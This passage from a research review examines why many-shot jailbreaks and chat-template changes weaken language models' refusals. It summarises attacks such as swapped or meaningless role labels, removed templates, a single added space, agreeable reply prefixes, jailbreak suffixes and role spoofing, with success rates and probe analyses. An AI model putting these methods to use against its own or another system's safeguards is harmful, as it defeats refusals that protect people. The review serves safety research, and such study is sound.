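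A test of translated requests therefore needs to record whether the model refused, complied or failed to understand, as Wei and colleagues did with their "unclear" category. If the test counts only harmful answers, a model that failed to understand the requests will look safe. Poor language skills are less likely to explain the results of the formatting experiment, because the researchers probably translated only the labels.

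### Could long prompts weaken safety on their own?

A model may also become less reliable as its context fills up, whatever the context contains. Kim and colleagues tested this by filling about 128,000 tokens with 128 long, 512 medium or 2,048 short harmful examples. Each prompt also contained a role-play instruction that encouraged harmful answers. The table gives the attack success rate at that length.

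| Model | 128 examples | 512 examples | 2,048 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.0% | 86.6% | 64.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.0% | 14.2% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0% | 4.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 88.3% | 84.8% | 80.0% |

The clearest evidence that length can matter more than the number of examples comes from Qwen2.5-7B. With 128 examples, the attack succeeded 92% of the time when they filled about 128,000 tokens, 4% when they filled about 32,000 and 2% when they filled about 8,000. For Llama-3.1-70B, the corresponding rates were 88%, 4% and 68%, with no simple trend. At full length, the attack mostly failed on the other four models. Kim and colleagues' conclusion that context length is the main factor therefore fits some models much better than others.

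Text without any examples could also get a model to answer harmful requests. Llama-3.1-70B gave harmful answers to 91% of the requests after about 8,000 tokens of ordinary essays, compared with 3% after about 500 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, the rate was 15% with essays but 95% with meaningless Latin-like text. Neither learning from harmful examples nor length alone explains these results.

Context length cannot easily explain the difference between label formats. Replacing two labels changes the length of each example by only a few tokens, so the standard and altered prompts in Anil and colleagues' experiment would have been almost equally long at the same number of shots. Length could still matter indirectly if unfamiliar labels made it harder for a model to keep track of a long dialogue. In that case, the difference should grow as the prompt gets longer. If the difference came from a gap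 in safety training, it should already appear in a prompt with a single request.

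## How does a model tell who is speaking when the labels are wrong?

A many-shot prompt can only teach a model how the assistant behaves if the model can tell which lines are the assistant's. Altered labels make this harder to different degrees. "Question" and "Answer" identify the right speakers in unfamiliar words, an invented label gives no information, and swapped labels identify the wrong speakers. Yet in the formatting experiment by Anil and colleagues, Claude 2.0 picked up the insulting pattern about as quickly in every format, so it must have had other ways to identify the speakers. Researchers have looked for these other ways in models' activations, the numbers a model computes for each token at each layer.

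### Labels with no meaning

Anil and colleagues replaced the usual labels with unrelated words. In one test "banana" marked the user and "orange" the assistant, and in another the labels were "bob" and "helen". They wanted to see whether the model would come to represent "orange" the way it represents the real assistant label.

They first worked out how the model distinguishes the real labels. They took 1,000 conversations from the training data for a preference model, which scores replies during reinforcement learning, and recorded the activations at the user and assistant labels. Then they subtracted one average from the other:

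v = (average activation at assistant labels) − (average activation at user labels)

Features that both labels share, such as marking the start of a turn, cancel out. The remaining direction, called the user-to-assistant vector, separates the two speakers.

Next they put the new labels into 100 test conversations. At each new label they computed the cosine similarity between its activation h and the vector v:

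cos(h, v) = (h · v) / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)

The result is 1 if h and v point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A positive value means the label is on the assistant's side, and a negative value means it is on the user's. Even a real label should fall short of 1, because its activation also carries information unrelated to the speaker. The difference between the two labels' values is therefore more informative than either value alone.

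The researchers took these measurements at layer 27 of 60 and averaged them separately for each label's first appearance, second appearance, and so on. The real labels kept roughly the same similarity throughout, while the new labels moved towards the correct sides over the first few exchanges.

In a harder version, the conversation began with a message from the assistant, unlike conversations in the model's training data. In one example that the researchers show token by token, the new labels are reversed at first, as if the model took the first speaker to be the user, but later become correct.

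A model reads from left to right, so when "banana" appears for the fourth time, the model's activation there can depend only on the text so far, not on the message that follows. The model might infer who is about to speak from the kind of message that followed "banana" before, which is how Anil and colleagues interpret the result. But it might also ignore the label and rely on turn-taking. If the last message read like an assistant's reply, the user probably speaks next. Both methods give the same answer when the speakers strictly alternate, so distinguishing them would require conversations in which one speaker sometimes sends two messages in a row.

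Some evidence suggests that models track speakers relative to whoever is currently speaking. *Slot Machines* (2026) examines how a model stores information about the people and things mentioned in a conversation. One part of the representation held things the current speaker had mentioned earlier, whether that speaker was the user or the assistant, so neither had a fixed place. This kind of tracking could work with any pair of labels, as long as the model can tell when the speaker changes.

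### Why the slope could stay the same

If a model identifies the speakers within a few exchanges, it can learn the same pattern from the rest of a long prompt at the usual rate. This fits the nearly unchanged slope.

Suppose a model learns nothing about insults from the first two examples because it is still working out the labels. After n examples, its NLL would be C(n − 2)^(−α) instead of C n^(−α). With α = 0.05, this is 3.5% higher than normal at 4 shots but only 0.3% higher at 32. The delay would be hard to see on the published plot.

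A toy model of in-context learning in the same paper suggests another reason why the slope might not depend on the labels. Early layers summarise each example at its last token, and an attention head, a component that gathers information from other tokens, averages the summaries. Later layers use the average to answer the final question. As n grows, the average settles and the expected success rate approaches its limit, with a remaining difference proportional to 1/n. This exponent of 1 comes from the averaging, so new labels could change the summaries, and with them the limit and the size of the remaining difference, but not the exponent. The toy model is only a rough guide, since its exponent is far from the roughly 0.05 suggested by the insult plot.

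### Why this doesn't explain the intercept

The altered formats seemed to help the attacker, even though having to learn the new labels should make the first few examples less effective and so slightly hinder the attack. Something other than the time the model needs to identify the speakers must therefore have lowered the intercept.

The model may represent a new label as less assistant-like than the real one, and so behave less like a polite assistant. The experiment with fruit and names cannot show whether this happens, because the researchers measured the vector but did not test whether changing it affects the model's replies.

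Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, did make such a change, using a related direction. They were studying models that play the user in order to test other AI systems. They asked Qwen 3.5 9B to reflect on each of 720 conversations, once from the user's point of view and once from the assistant's, and took the difference between the average activations for the two viewpoints as the direction. They then pushed the model's activations along this direction while it wrote requests.

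Pushing the model towards the user made the requests shorter and more casual, and raised their average score for resemblance to real users' messages from 1.51 to 3.76 on a scale from 1 to 5. Pushing it towards the assistant lowered the score to 1.05. The user direction also pointed modestly away from most of the 20 assistant-like traits that Jeong and colleagues examined, particularly being accommodating, rational and cooperative. So a model that represents itself as less of an assistant could plausibly become ruder. But Jeong and colleagues derived the direction from written reflections, not from role labels, and did not test refusals.

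This explanation also doesn't fit the slopes of the lines well. If a new label lowers the NLL because it isn't yet assistant-like, the gap should shrink as the model learns what the label means. For example, if the standard line has an α of 0.05, and the altered line starts 5% lower at 2 shots and meets it at 32, the altered line's α would be about 0.031. That is too large a change in slope to fit the experiment. The explanation could still hold if the new labels never became as assistant-like as the real ones, because part of the gap would then remain. The researchers say the similarity grew, but not that it reached the level of the real labels.

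A new label could also match the real one along this vector and still differ in other respects, because the vector is only one of the thousands of directions that a large model's activations can contain. For example, a model could recognise "orange" as the assistant without the label triggering any safety behaviour that training had tied to the original.

### When the writing style contradicts the label

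A swapped label gives a model false information about the speaker, while a meaningless label like "Banana" gives it none. Ye and colleagues studied a model's activations when the label and the writing style suggest different roles. They used role probes, simple classifiers that estimate a token's role from its activation.

In ordinary conversations, text under the user's label tends to look like questions and requests, and text under the assistant's label like helpful answers. A probe trained on such conversations could learn to recognise these styles without learning anything about labels. Ye and colleagues avoided this by placing each of 250 passages of ordinary text, mostly from the web, under five different labels: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. The reasoning label marks a model's working before it answers, and the tool label marks outside data such as a web page.

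Because the words were identical under all five labels, the probe could distinguish the roles only by the label. The researchers also left the label tokens out of the training data, so the probe had to learn how a label changes the activations of the text after it. For models that put reasoning before the answer, they added filler text so that the probe could not use position either.

They then applied the probes to three versions of a conversation about growing tomatoes between a user and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b: one with the correct labels, one with no labels, and one with everything under the user's label. The table gives the average probability that the probes assigned to each text's true role.

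| Original source of the text | Correct labels | No labels | All under the user's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| Assistant's answers | 96% | 92% | 92% |
| User's messages | 74% | 75% | 82% |

The labels made very little difference. When the model's reasoning was labelled as user text, it still scored 85% as reasoning and 2% as user text. The probe had learned to detect the effects of labels, so the high scores without labels suggest that a text's style changes the activations in much the same way as a label does. Ye and colleagues use the term "role confusion" for cases where a model represents text as coming from a source other than the one its label gives.

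They found similar results in 200 conversations with each of four models. This time they placed user and assistant text under the tool label and again measured how strongly the probe associated the text with its original role.

| Model | User text, correct label | User text, tool label | Assistant text, correct label | Assistant text, tool label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 96.8% | 85.1% |
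| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 100.0% | 93.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 92.7% | 90.4% |

The wrong label lowered the scores by 2 to 12 percentage points, so labels mattered, but much less than style. Swapped labels would probably not confuse such models much about who is asking and who is answering, as long as the text itself makes this clear.

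A message's position also affects which role the model assigns to it. In another test on gpt-oss-20b, the researchers removed the labels from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted a correctly labelled system message about 100 tokens in. The probe scored that message at only about 5% as system text, while unlabelled text near the beginning scored close to 100%. Similarly, in the conversations that began with the assistant, the model at first seemed to take the first speaker for the user.

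Ye and colleagues also tested attacks in which text imitates a more trusted role. These attacks succeeded 9% of the time when the text's probe scores were lowest and 90% when they were highest. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that many-shot prompts may work partly because this confusion builds up over a long text.

### Do models go by style alone?

Later work suggests that Ye and colleagues go too far in arguing that, to a model, sounding like a role is indistinguishable from having it. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) distinguish cues in a message's content, such as its style and meaning, from cues in its structure, such as labels and the markers between messages. They asked models whether a quoted snippet had come from a tool. In one test, only the content was misleading. In another, the messages contained random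 web text, so their style did not indicate the speaker, but imitations of the template's markers suggested the wrong one.

Models differed in which cues misled them. Misleading content hardly ever fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but false structure did. Misleading content fooled GPT-5.4 more often. The results depended on how the researchers worded the question, so they do not reliably rank the models.

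Edelman and colleagues attribute the differences to the training data. In normal conversations, content and structure point to the same speaker, so a model can do well in training by relying on either. The training loss therefore does not favor the correct rule, which is to trust only the template's own markers.

In one experiment, a small transformer trained on ordinary conversations relied on content to tell who was speaking. After further training on examples whose content contradicted the label, it relied on structure instead, but it could not distinguish real markers from imitations. Similarly, fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B against misleading content raised its accuracy on new examples of that kind from 0% to 100%, but its accuracy stayed at 0% when false structure imitated Qwen's own template.

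A model's response to swapped labels may therefore depend on whether it identifies speakers by content or by label. A model that relies on content would treat the curious speaker as the user and the rude one as the assistant, so the prompt would teach it that assistants are rude. A model that relies on labels would not learn this, because it would read the prompt as a rude user talking to an assistant who asks questions. A difference in cues might help explain why random labels weakened the attack on Llama 3.1 8B while altered labels seemed to strengthen it on Claude 2.0, although neither experiment measured which cues the model used.

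Insults don't sound like an AI assistant. If style affects the model more than role labels do, it may represent insulting replies as less assistant-like in every format, even with the correct label. Nobody appears to have tested role probes on the insult prompts.

### How far can the activations be trusted?

The two main studies took measurements at different points in the text. Anil and colleagues compared user and assistant at the labels, before the model had read the next message. Ye and colleagues measured the text after the labels, and their most prominent result concerns reasoning, a role that Claude 2.0's format did not have. Their results for user and assistant text are closer to the formatting experiment, but they come from newer models with different templates. Together, the studies suggest that a model forms an expectation about who will speak next and that the style of the message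 then also affects how the model represents its source, though no one has shown both in the same model.

A probe score of 85% is the probe's estimate, not a measure of the model's confidence, and a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) adapted the role probes to two other models and tested them on prompts with instructions hidden in outside text. They report the results as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the AUROC was 0.82 for successful attacks and 0.63 for unsuccessful ones. On Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, it was 0.80 and 0.76. The scores were therefore related to what the models did, but only moderately on Gemma. This was not a strict replication, because the test measured how closely text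 resembled a system message, which Ye and colleagues had not used to predict attacks of this kind.

A probe's accuracy also depends on how it is trained. Edelman and colleagues trained probes on whole conversations of random tokens, and these probes detected over 99% of successful imitations of another role without false alarms. They also tried more than 100 versions of the single-message probes that Ye and colleagues had used, and even the best did significantly worse. This supports the idea that models carry a readable signal about who is speaking, but the exact percentages from the earlier probes are less dependable.

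A direction can also change its meaning during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated true answers from false ones. After a few turns in which the user asked for the opposite of the real answer, false answers scored as true. When the researchers adjusted the direction to withstand this, it still reversed on questions related to certain role-play conversations, but not on general questions. The user-to-assistant vector looks more stable, since the real labels kept roughly the same similarity to it throughout the test conversations, but that may not hold in a prompt with hundreds of insults.

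A more direct test would use the insult prompts. A researcher could measure the user-to-assistant vector in all four formats, then shift the model's representations of the altered labels along it until they matched those of the real labels. If this raised the NLL to the standard line, a weaker representation of the assistant would explain the lower intercept. If the gap remained, the model would be identifying the assistant correctly but still treating the familiar label differently.

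## Are refusals tied to the exact chat format used in training?

Many-shot prompts make it hard to tell whether altered labels weaken refusals, because the model is also learning from the examples. Several studies avoid this problem by sending a single harmful request in different formats. If refusals depended on the exact format used in training, any departure from it should make the model more likely to comply. Some departures do, but others make little difference or lead to more refusals.

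### Removing or replacing the template

In *ChatBug*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested models on the 520 requests in AdvBench, a benchmark of direct harmful requests. They sent each request in the model's own chat template, with all the template's tokens removed, and in two templates made for other models. These were the simple template of Vicuna, an open model, and ChatML, an OpenAI format that marks each message with special tokens. The table gives the percentage of replies that Llama Guard 2, a model trained to classify harmful text, judged harmful.

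| Model | Own template | No template | Vicuna's template | ChatML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 3.7 | 40.4 | (its own) | 37.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.9 | 55.6 | 4.6 | 9.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 12.7 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0 | 50.0 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3 | 76.9 | 77.7 | not tested |

Removing the chat template weakened refusals in all five models, but replacing it with another had mixed effects. Llama 3 refused almost everything in both substitute templates, and Mistral refused more often in them than in its own. GPT-3.5 was as vulnerable in Vicuna's template as with no template, and Vicuna was nearly as vulnerable in ChatML as with no template.

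An unfamiliar format is therefore not enough to make a model comply. Llama 3 still refused prompts in ChatML, which lacked its own role markers, even though its training probably included few refusals in that format. Jiang and colleagues conclude that safety training carries over from one template to another. This fits the results for Llama and Mistral, but not for the other two models.

A substitute template still shows the model a conversation in which an assistant is about to reply. A bare request lacks that cue, so the model may treat it like any other text. The results for Llama and Mistral are therefore more consistent with web-like prompts bringing back pretrained behaviour than with refusals needing particular tokens. For GPT-3.5 and Vicuna, a lack of refusal examples in other formats remains a plausible explanation.

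Removing the template does not always turn a refusal into a harmful answer. About 91% of Vicuna's replies without a template contained no standard refusal phrase, but Llama Guard classified only 40% as harmful. Many of the others may have been irrelevant, since a model without a template may continue the request instead of answering it.

Jiang and colleagues also compared the probability of prewritten harmful replies with and without the template. Within the first ten tokens, removing the template made these replies about 10^10 times as probable on average, equivalent to a fall of 23 in NLL for a single reply. A few requests with very large increases could dominate this average, and Jiang and colleagues report no comparison with a model that lacked safety training. The success rates are therefore better evidence that refusals became weaker.

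Changing the format can also strengthen other jailbreaks. On Llama 2, removing the chat template worked on 12.7% of requests, and GPTFuzzer, a program that automatically rewrites jailbreak prompts, worked on 7.3%. Combined, they worked on 83%, far more than the roughly 19% expected if they had acted independently. A many-shot prompt with altered labels also combines a format change with another attack, so labels that matter little in a single request could matter more there.

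### Removing parts of the template

A template contains several kinds of token, and removing all of them at once does not show which ones matter. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) removed them separately from the prompts of three small models. They took 320 harmful behaviours from the HarmBench benchmark and generated five requests for each. The table gives the percentage of responses that HarmBench's classifier classified as harmful.

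| Prompt format | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full chat template | 12.2 | 11.6 | 17.7 |
| No markers for the start of the text or the end of a turn | 16.4 | 15.7 | 32.4 |
| No role labels | 22.3 | 17.8 | 48.8 |
| "Instruction" and "Response" headings | 35.4 | 17.8 | 33.9 |
| Request alone | 35.7 | 14.5 | 32.1 |

Without the role labels, the rate of harmful responses rose in all three models, by about 6 percentage points for Gemma, 10 for Llama and 31 for Qwen.

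The format with "Instruction" and "Response" headings resembles the "Question" and "Answer" labels in the many-shot experiment by Anil and colleagues. All three models gave more harmful responses in this format even though the prompt contained no examples, as we would expect if safety training had a gap. On SORRY-Bench, a benchmark covering 44 categories of unsafe request, the rate of harmful responses also rose, from 27% to 35% for Llama, from 16% to 20% for Gemma and from 36% to 45% for Qwen. But this format also removes the template's other tokens and adds a sentence introducing the task, so the headings may not have caused the whole increase.

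Larger changes to the template also didn't always produce more harmful responses. Qwen gave harmful responses 49% of the time without role labels, but only 32% when the researchers removed the rest of the template too. Gemma was almost as safe with the request alone as with its full template. If only distance from the training format mattered, the bare request should have been the most effective prompt for every model. A template with missing labels may be more confusing to a model than a bare question, because pretraining includes many bare questions. A model may also be less likely to answer a bare request at all.

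The effect of the markers also depends on the requests. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 2 7B Chat using a format with "Instruction" and "Response" headings, with and without Llama's chat markers around it. On AdvBench, the model gave almost no harmful answers in either case. On DirectHarm4, a set of 400 requests the researchers chose from categories where fine-tuned models tended to fail, the rate of harmful answers was 4.75% with the markers and 16.25% without them. The wording was the same, so the markers alone made the model safer on these harder requests.

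But a chat template does not make every model safer. Kim, Park and Choi (2026), in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, asked models 210 harmful questions with and without their templates. The template lowered the attack success rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 32.9% to 16.7%, but raised it on Qwen3-4B from 24.3% to 42.4%. It also lowered the rate for Llama and raised it for Qwen when the researchers posed the questions as unfinished sentences, which the models tended to complete.

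The rise on Qwen3-4B may partly reflect the scoring. An AI judge rated the harmfulness of each reply from 0 to 1, and Kim, Park and Choi counted any score above 0 as a successful attack. But the judge's instructions classed scores up to 0.2 as safe and assigned 0.2 to explanations of general cybersecurity concepts, so a cautious answer that discussed the topic could count as a success. The measured rate of harmful answers also depended on who or what judged them. For the Llama model's answers to complete questions without a template, the main judge rated 32.9% harmful, human raters 24.8% and OpenAI's moderation tool 5.7%.

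A low success rate without a template can also come from a model failing to answer rather than refusing. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 0% on complete questions because it ended its output almost immediately. If Qwen3-4B sometimes failed to answer questions without the template, applying it could raise the number of harmful answers by making the model answer more often. The published rates do not separate this effect from a weaker tendency to refuse.

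### A single extra character

Much smaller changes to the template can have larger effects. In *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, the researchers added one space to the end of the template, just before the model's reply. On 100 AdvBench requests, the share of replies without a refusal rose from 3% to 100% for Vicuna 7B, from 8% to 62% for ChatGLM 6B and from 21% to 58% for Mistral 7B. Llama 2 still refused every request, and Llama 3 refused all but 3%. The researchers counted any reply without standard refusal phrases as a non-refusal. When they read 80 of the replies, they agreed with the automatic label for 74.

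The extra space leaves the speakers and the rest of the template unchanged, so its effect probably comes from what usually follows a space in pretraining. Tokenisers normally join a space to the word after it, and a space is a separate token only in unusual places. In 10,000 samples of web text, the token after a separate space was most often a number. None of the models began a reply with a number with their normal templates, but many did after the extra space. The researchers suggest that the number starts a list, which makes a refusal less likely.

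Llama 2 may have resisted because it already begins every reply with a space. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of Vicuna on 1,000 examples from a general instruction dataset, adding a space to the start of the examples for one copy. The extra-space attack then succeeded 23% of the time on that copy and 99% on the other.

Retraining on the dataset restored most of the model's refusals in the altered format, even though the dataset was not a collection of refusals. This would be expected if the space had brought back pretrained behaviour. However, other punctuation marks still bypassed the retrained model's refusals.

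### What happens at the template tokens?

Most chat templates put a few fixed tokens, including the assistant's label, between the user's request and the reply. The model predicts the first word of its reply from its activations at the last of these tokens. These tokens are the same in every conversation, which makes them a convenient place for the model to gather information about the request.

Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* that models rely too much on information gathered in the template region when deciding whether a request is safe. They call this "template-anchored safety alignment" and report finding it in a range of models. They say it helps explain why simple attacks can succeed by changing how a model begins its reply. They also found that detaching the safety mechanism from the template region showed promise for making models less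 vulnerable.

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) tests whether activations at the template tokens affect refusal. It studies jailbreaks that add a string of text, usually found by automated search, to the end of a request. The experiment used 300 pairs of prompts that made the same request with different strings, one that failed and one that succeeded. The researchers ran the failed prompt but replaced its attention outputs, which carry information from earlier in the text, with those from the successful prompt at the template tokens. In most cases, this was enough to make the model comply.

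A familiar template does not guarantee a refusal, however. When Jiang and colleagues kept Llama 3's template but began the assistant's reply with a short, agreeable phrase, the model gave harmful answers to 84% of requests, compared with 50% when they removed the template.

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, found that the assistant's label could restore refusals in such cases. They gave models the beginning of a harmful reply, up to thousands of tokens long, and most models continued it. When the researchers inserted the assistant's header (the template tokens that introduce its turn) partway through, many models stopped and refused. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens of a harmful reply. With the header inserted, it refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens.

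To see what information the header carried, Zhang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on activations from harmful and harmless conversations. Classifiers that used the inserted header were more than 99.5% accurate across several model families, and consistently more accurate than those that used the latest token of the reply. The word "assistant" was one of the best tokens to read, while a line break was much less useful. On a DeepSeek model, the classifier detected nearly all the harmful replies, but inserting the header was less effective at making the model refuse.

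These studies show that the template region matters, but not that refusals depend on its exact tokens. A model must have the information it needs to refuse by the last token before its reply, so if the label were "Answer", the same information might gather there. Unlike a line break, an inserted header also begins a new turn, which is a natural place to refuse. A better comparison would insert "Answer", or the header from another model's template, and measure how often the model refused. Llama 3's refusals in ChatML suggest that some models would still refuse often.

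### How harmless training can weaken refusals

Fine-tuning a safe model on harmless data can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. If refusals depended only on what a request means, the format of the harmless data should have little effect on this drop in refusals. To test the effect of format, Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, and then gave it harmful requests.

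They used several formats for both training and testing. The table shows the results for three of them on DirectHarm4. All three used Llama's chat markers. One also had the "Instruction" and "Response" headings, and another had a safety prompt telling the model to be helpful and safe. The figures are the percentages of replies that GPT-4 gave the highest of five harmfulness scores.

| Format used for fine-tuning | Tested in plain chat format | Tested with headings | Tested with safety prompt |
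|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.8 | 4.8 | 0.0 |
| Plain chat format | 11.0 | 20.5 | 1.1 |
| Headings | 8.1 | 46.4 | 1.0 |
| Safety prompt | 6.8 | 18.9 | 18.1 |

In each test format, the least safe model was the one fine-tuned on maths in that same format. The effect was clearest with the safety prompt. The rate of harmful answers was about 1% when the researchers added the prompt only after fine-tuning, but 18% when they had also used it during fine-tuning. Lyu and colleagues therefore recommend leaving the safety prompt out of fine-tuning and adding it when the model is in use. The model fine-tuned in the plain chat format kept most of what it had learned when they did this, solving 30.0% of the maths problems, compared with 33.5% for the model that had the safety prompt throughout.

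Refusals are not tied to one exact format, because fine-tuning in one format also weakened safety in similar ones. Models that learned maths with one safety prompt became noticeably less safe when the researchers tested them with different safety prompts. The pattern was less regular in other experiments. When Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset, all three models gave harmful answers 43% to 46% of the time in the format with headings. In the plain chat format, GPT-3.5 was less safe after fine-tuning on maths with the safety prompt than after fine-tuning on maths in the plain format. Lyu and colleagues say the mechanism behind their results is not well understood.

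Budathoki and colleagues found a similar effect in distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from a larger "teacher". The students were the three models whose templates they had taken apart, and each learned from about 11,400 harmless instructions and answers. The training loss gave equal weight to predicting the written answers and matching the teacher's probabilities for each token. They trained one copy of each student in its chat template and another in the format with "Instruction" and "Response" headings, then tested both in the chat template.

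Llama, Gemma and Qwen were each less safe after training in the chat template than after training in the other format, on each of four benchmarks. On HarmBench, Llama's rate of harmful responses rose from 12% to 40% after training in the chat template and to 30% after training in the other format. Gemma's rose from 12% to 20% with the chat template and to 14% with the other format. Qwen's rose from 18% to 31% with the chat template and hardly changed with the other format.

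The two copies began with the same weights and learned from the same instructions and answers, so the content of the data cannot explain the difference. Every example in the chat template teaches the student to give a helpful answer just after the assistant's label, where it had previously learned to refuse harmful requests. Budathoki and colleagues hypothesize that this may weaken the connection between the label and refusal, and that examples without the label should weaken it less. Their hypothesis is the main reason to think that refusals are partly tied to the chat format.

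If refusals are tied to the exact chat format used in training, training in the format with headings should weaken refusals more in that format than in the chat template. The researchers tested both copies in both formats. The table shows the change on SORRY-Bench, in percentage points, compared with the same model in the same test format before distillation.

| Training format | Test format | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
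|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat template | Chat template | +4.1 | +35.3 | +4.7 |
| Chat template | Headings | +19.2 | +51.6 | +9.2 |
| Headings | Chat template | +0.6 | +3.1 | −1.4 |
| Headings | Headings | +15.5 | +21.1 | +12.7 |

Training with headings weakened refusals in that format but left them almost intact in the chat template, whereas training in the chat template weakened refusals in both formats. Refusals in the format with headings therefore seem to depend partly on something the model learned in the chat template. This would also explain how a model can refuse in a format that its safety training did not cover. On HarmBench, Gemma and Qwen again lost more refusals in the format with headings after training in it, but Llama's compliance rate rose by 18 points in the chat template and fell by 2 with headings.

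That result for Llama may be unusual. When Budathoki and colleagues used two other versions of the distillation loss, training with headings left Llama's HarmBench rate at about 12.5% in the chat template, almost the same as before training. Training in the chat template still raised it to about 26%.

The copies trained in the chat template also improved more at following harmless instructions, so the format affected more than refusals. On a scale that measures overlap with reference answers, they scored 29 to 30, compared with 24 to 25 for the copies trained with headings and 20 to 22 for the original students. Training in one format may have less effect on any behaviour in another format, including refusal. If so, refusals would still be linked to format, but the link would not be specific to them.

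The teacher's format mattered too. When only the student used the chat template, the HarmBench rates were 13% for both Llama and Gemma, close to where they started. When only the teacher used it, the rates were 11% for Llama and 13% for Gemma. The rates rose most when both used it, although Llama's also rose to 30% when neither did. Budathoki and colleagues call the student's template the main driver, but these figures suggest that the combination matters more. Repeating the assistant's label in the student's training examples was not enough to cause much damage.

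The students' activations changed along with their behaviour. Budathoki and colleagues measured each model's refusal direction, the difference between its average activations for harmful and harmless prompts, before and after distillation. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.97 to 0.99 after training with headings, but after training in the chat template it was 0.75 for Llama and just over 0.5 for Gemma and Qwen.

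The harmless prompts in this measurement came from the same dataset as the training examples. Training in the chat template could therefore have changed the direction by altering how the model represents those prompts, even if its representation of harmful ones stayed the same. Preserving the direction is also not enough to preserve safety. After training with headings, Llama's direction had a similarity of 0.97 to the original, but the model's HarmBench rate had risen from 12% to 30%.

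A small test suggests that the direction does affect refusals. Budathoki and colleagues added the original refusal direction to the activations of the students trained with headings, then tested them on 40 harmful prompts. The rate of harmful responses fell from 15% to 5% for Llama, from 7.5% to zero for Gemma and from 12.5% to zero for Qwen.

Like its format, the content of harmless fine-tuning data can affect how much it weakens a model's safety guardrails. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) found that harmless datasets did more damage when the model represented them similarly to its original safety data. Training in the familiar chat template may increase this similarity, but the experiments on templates did not measure it.

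### Teaching refusals in other formats

A developer can try to repair refusals by adding examples of them to the fine-tuning data. Lyu and colleagues took the maths problems used for fine-tuning and added 2,483 harmful requests paired with safe replies. In the plain chat format, this reduced harmful answers on DirectHarm4 from 11% to 0.25%. On 100 harmful requests that began like maths problems, the rate fell only from 22% to 14%, still above the 4% measured before any fine-tuning. The added examples were mostly short, direct requests, and the refusals learned from them did not fully carry over to requests in a different style.

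Jiang and colleagues trained Vicuna to refuse in altered formats, using 60% of their attack examples for training and the rest for testing. After five passes through the data, the rate of harmful answers had fallen from 40% to 3% for prompts without a template, but only from 38% to 33% for prompts in ChatML. After 20 passes, both rates were zero. The test used the same kinds of attack as the training, so it doesn't show whether Vicuna would also refuse in a format it had never seen.

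The training also made Vicuna less useful. Its score on MT-Bench, a 10-point test of conversation and instruction following, fell from 6.28 to 6.15 after five passes and to 6.02 after 20. Jiang and colleagues consider this a significant loss, comparable to dropping from about the level of Llama 2 70B Chat to below that of the 7B version.

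## Does translating a prompt make a model less likely to refuse?

Translation can change three parts of a many-shot prompt: the role labels, the example dialogues and the final request. Anil and colleagues probably translated only the labels. Translating the examples changes the text that the model picks up the harmful pattern from. Translating the request could make it harder for the model to recognise harm or to refuse. Most research on language and jailbreaks is about translated requests sent without any examples.

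Translating a request usually changes the language of the reply too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says that Claude typically responds in the language of the user's input. This could matter because Wei and colleagues' Base64 attack worked much better when the reply had to be encoded as well as the request. If translation weakens refusals, the cause could be the unfamiliar language of the request or of the reply's opening. A researcher could separate these two effects by translating the request and asking for an answer in English.

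### Translated examples

In *Compromesso! Italian Many-Shot Jailbreaks Undermine the Safety of Large Language Models*, Pernisi, Hovy and Röttger (2024) tested many-shot jailbreaking entirely in Italian. They took 418 harmful requests from two English test sets and had a model without safety training write compliant answers. They then machine-translated the pairs and corrected the translations by hand. The prompts labelled each request "DOMANDA" and each answer "RISPOSTA", the Italian words for question and answer. They tested six small open models: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, two Qwen 1.5 models and two Gemma models.

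Pernisi and colleagues found that many-shot jailbreaking works in Italian on small models. On average, the share of unsafe answers rose from 68% at one shot to 84% at 32 shots. GPT-4 classified the answers, and its labels matched one researcher's on 99% of a sample of 300. But the researchers did not run the same prompts in English, so we can't tell from this experiment whether Italian made the attack more or less effective.

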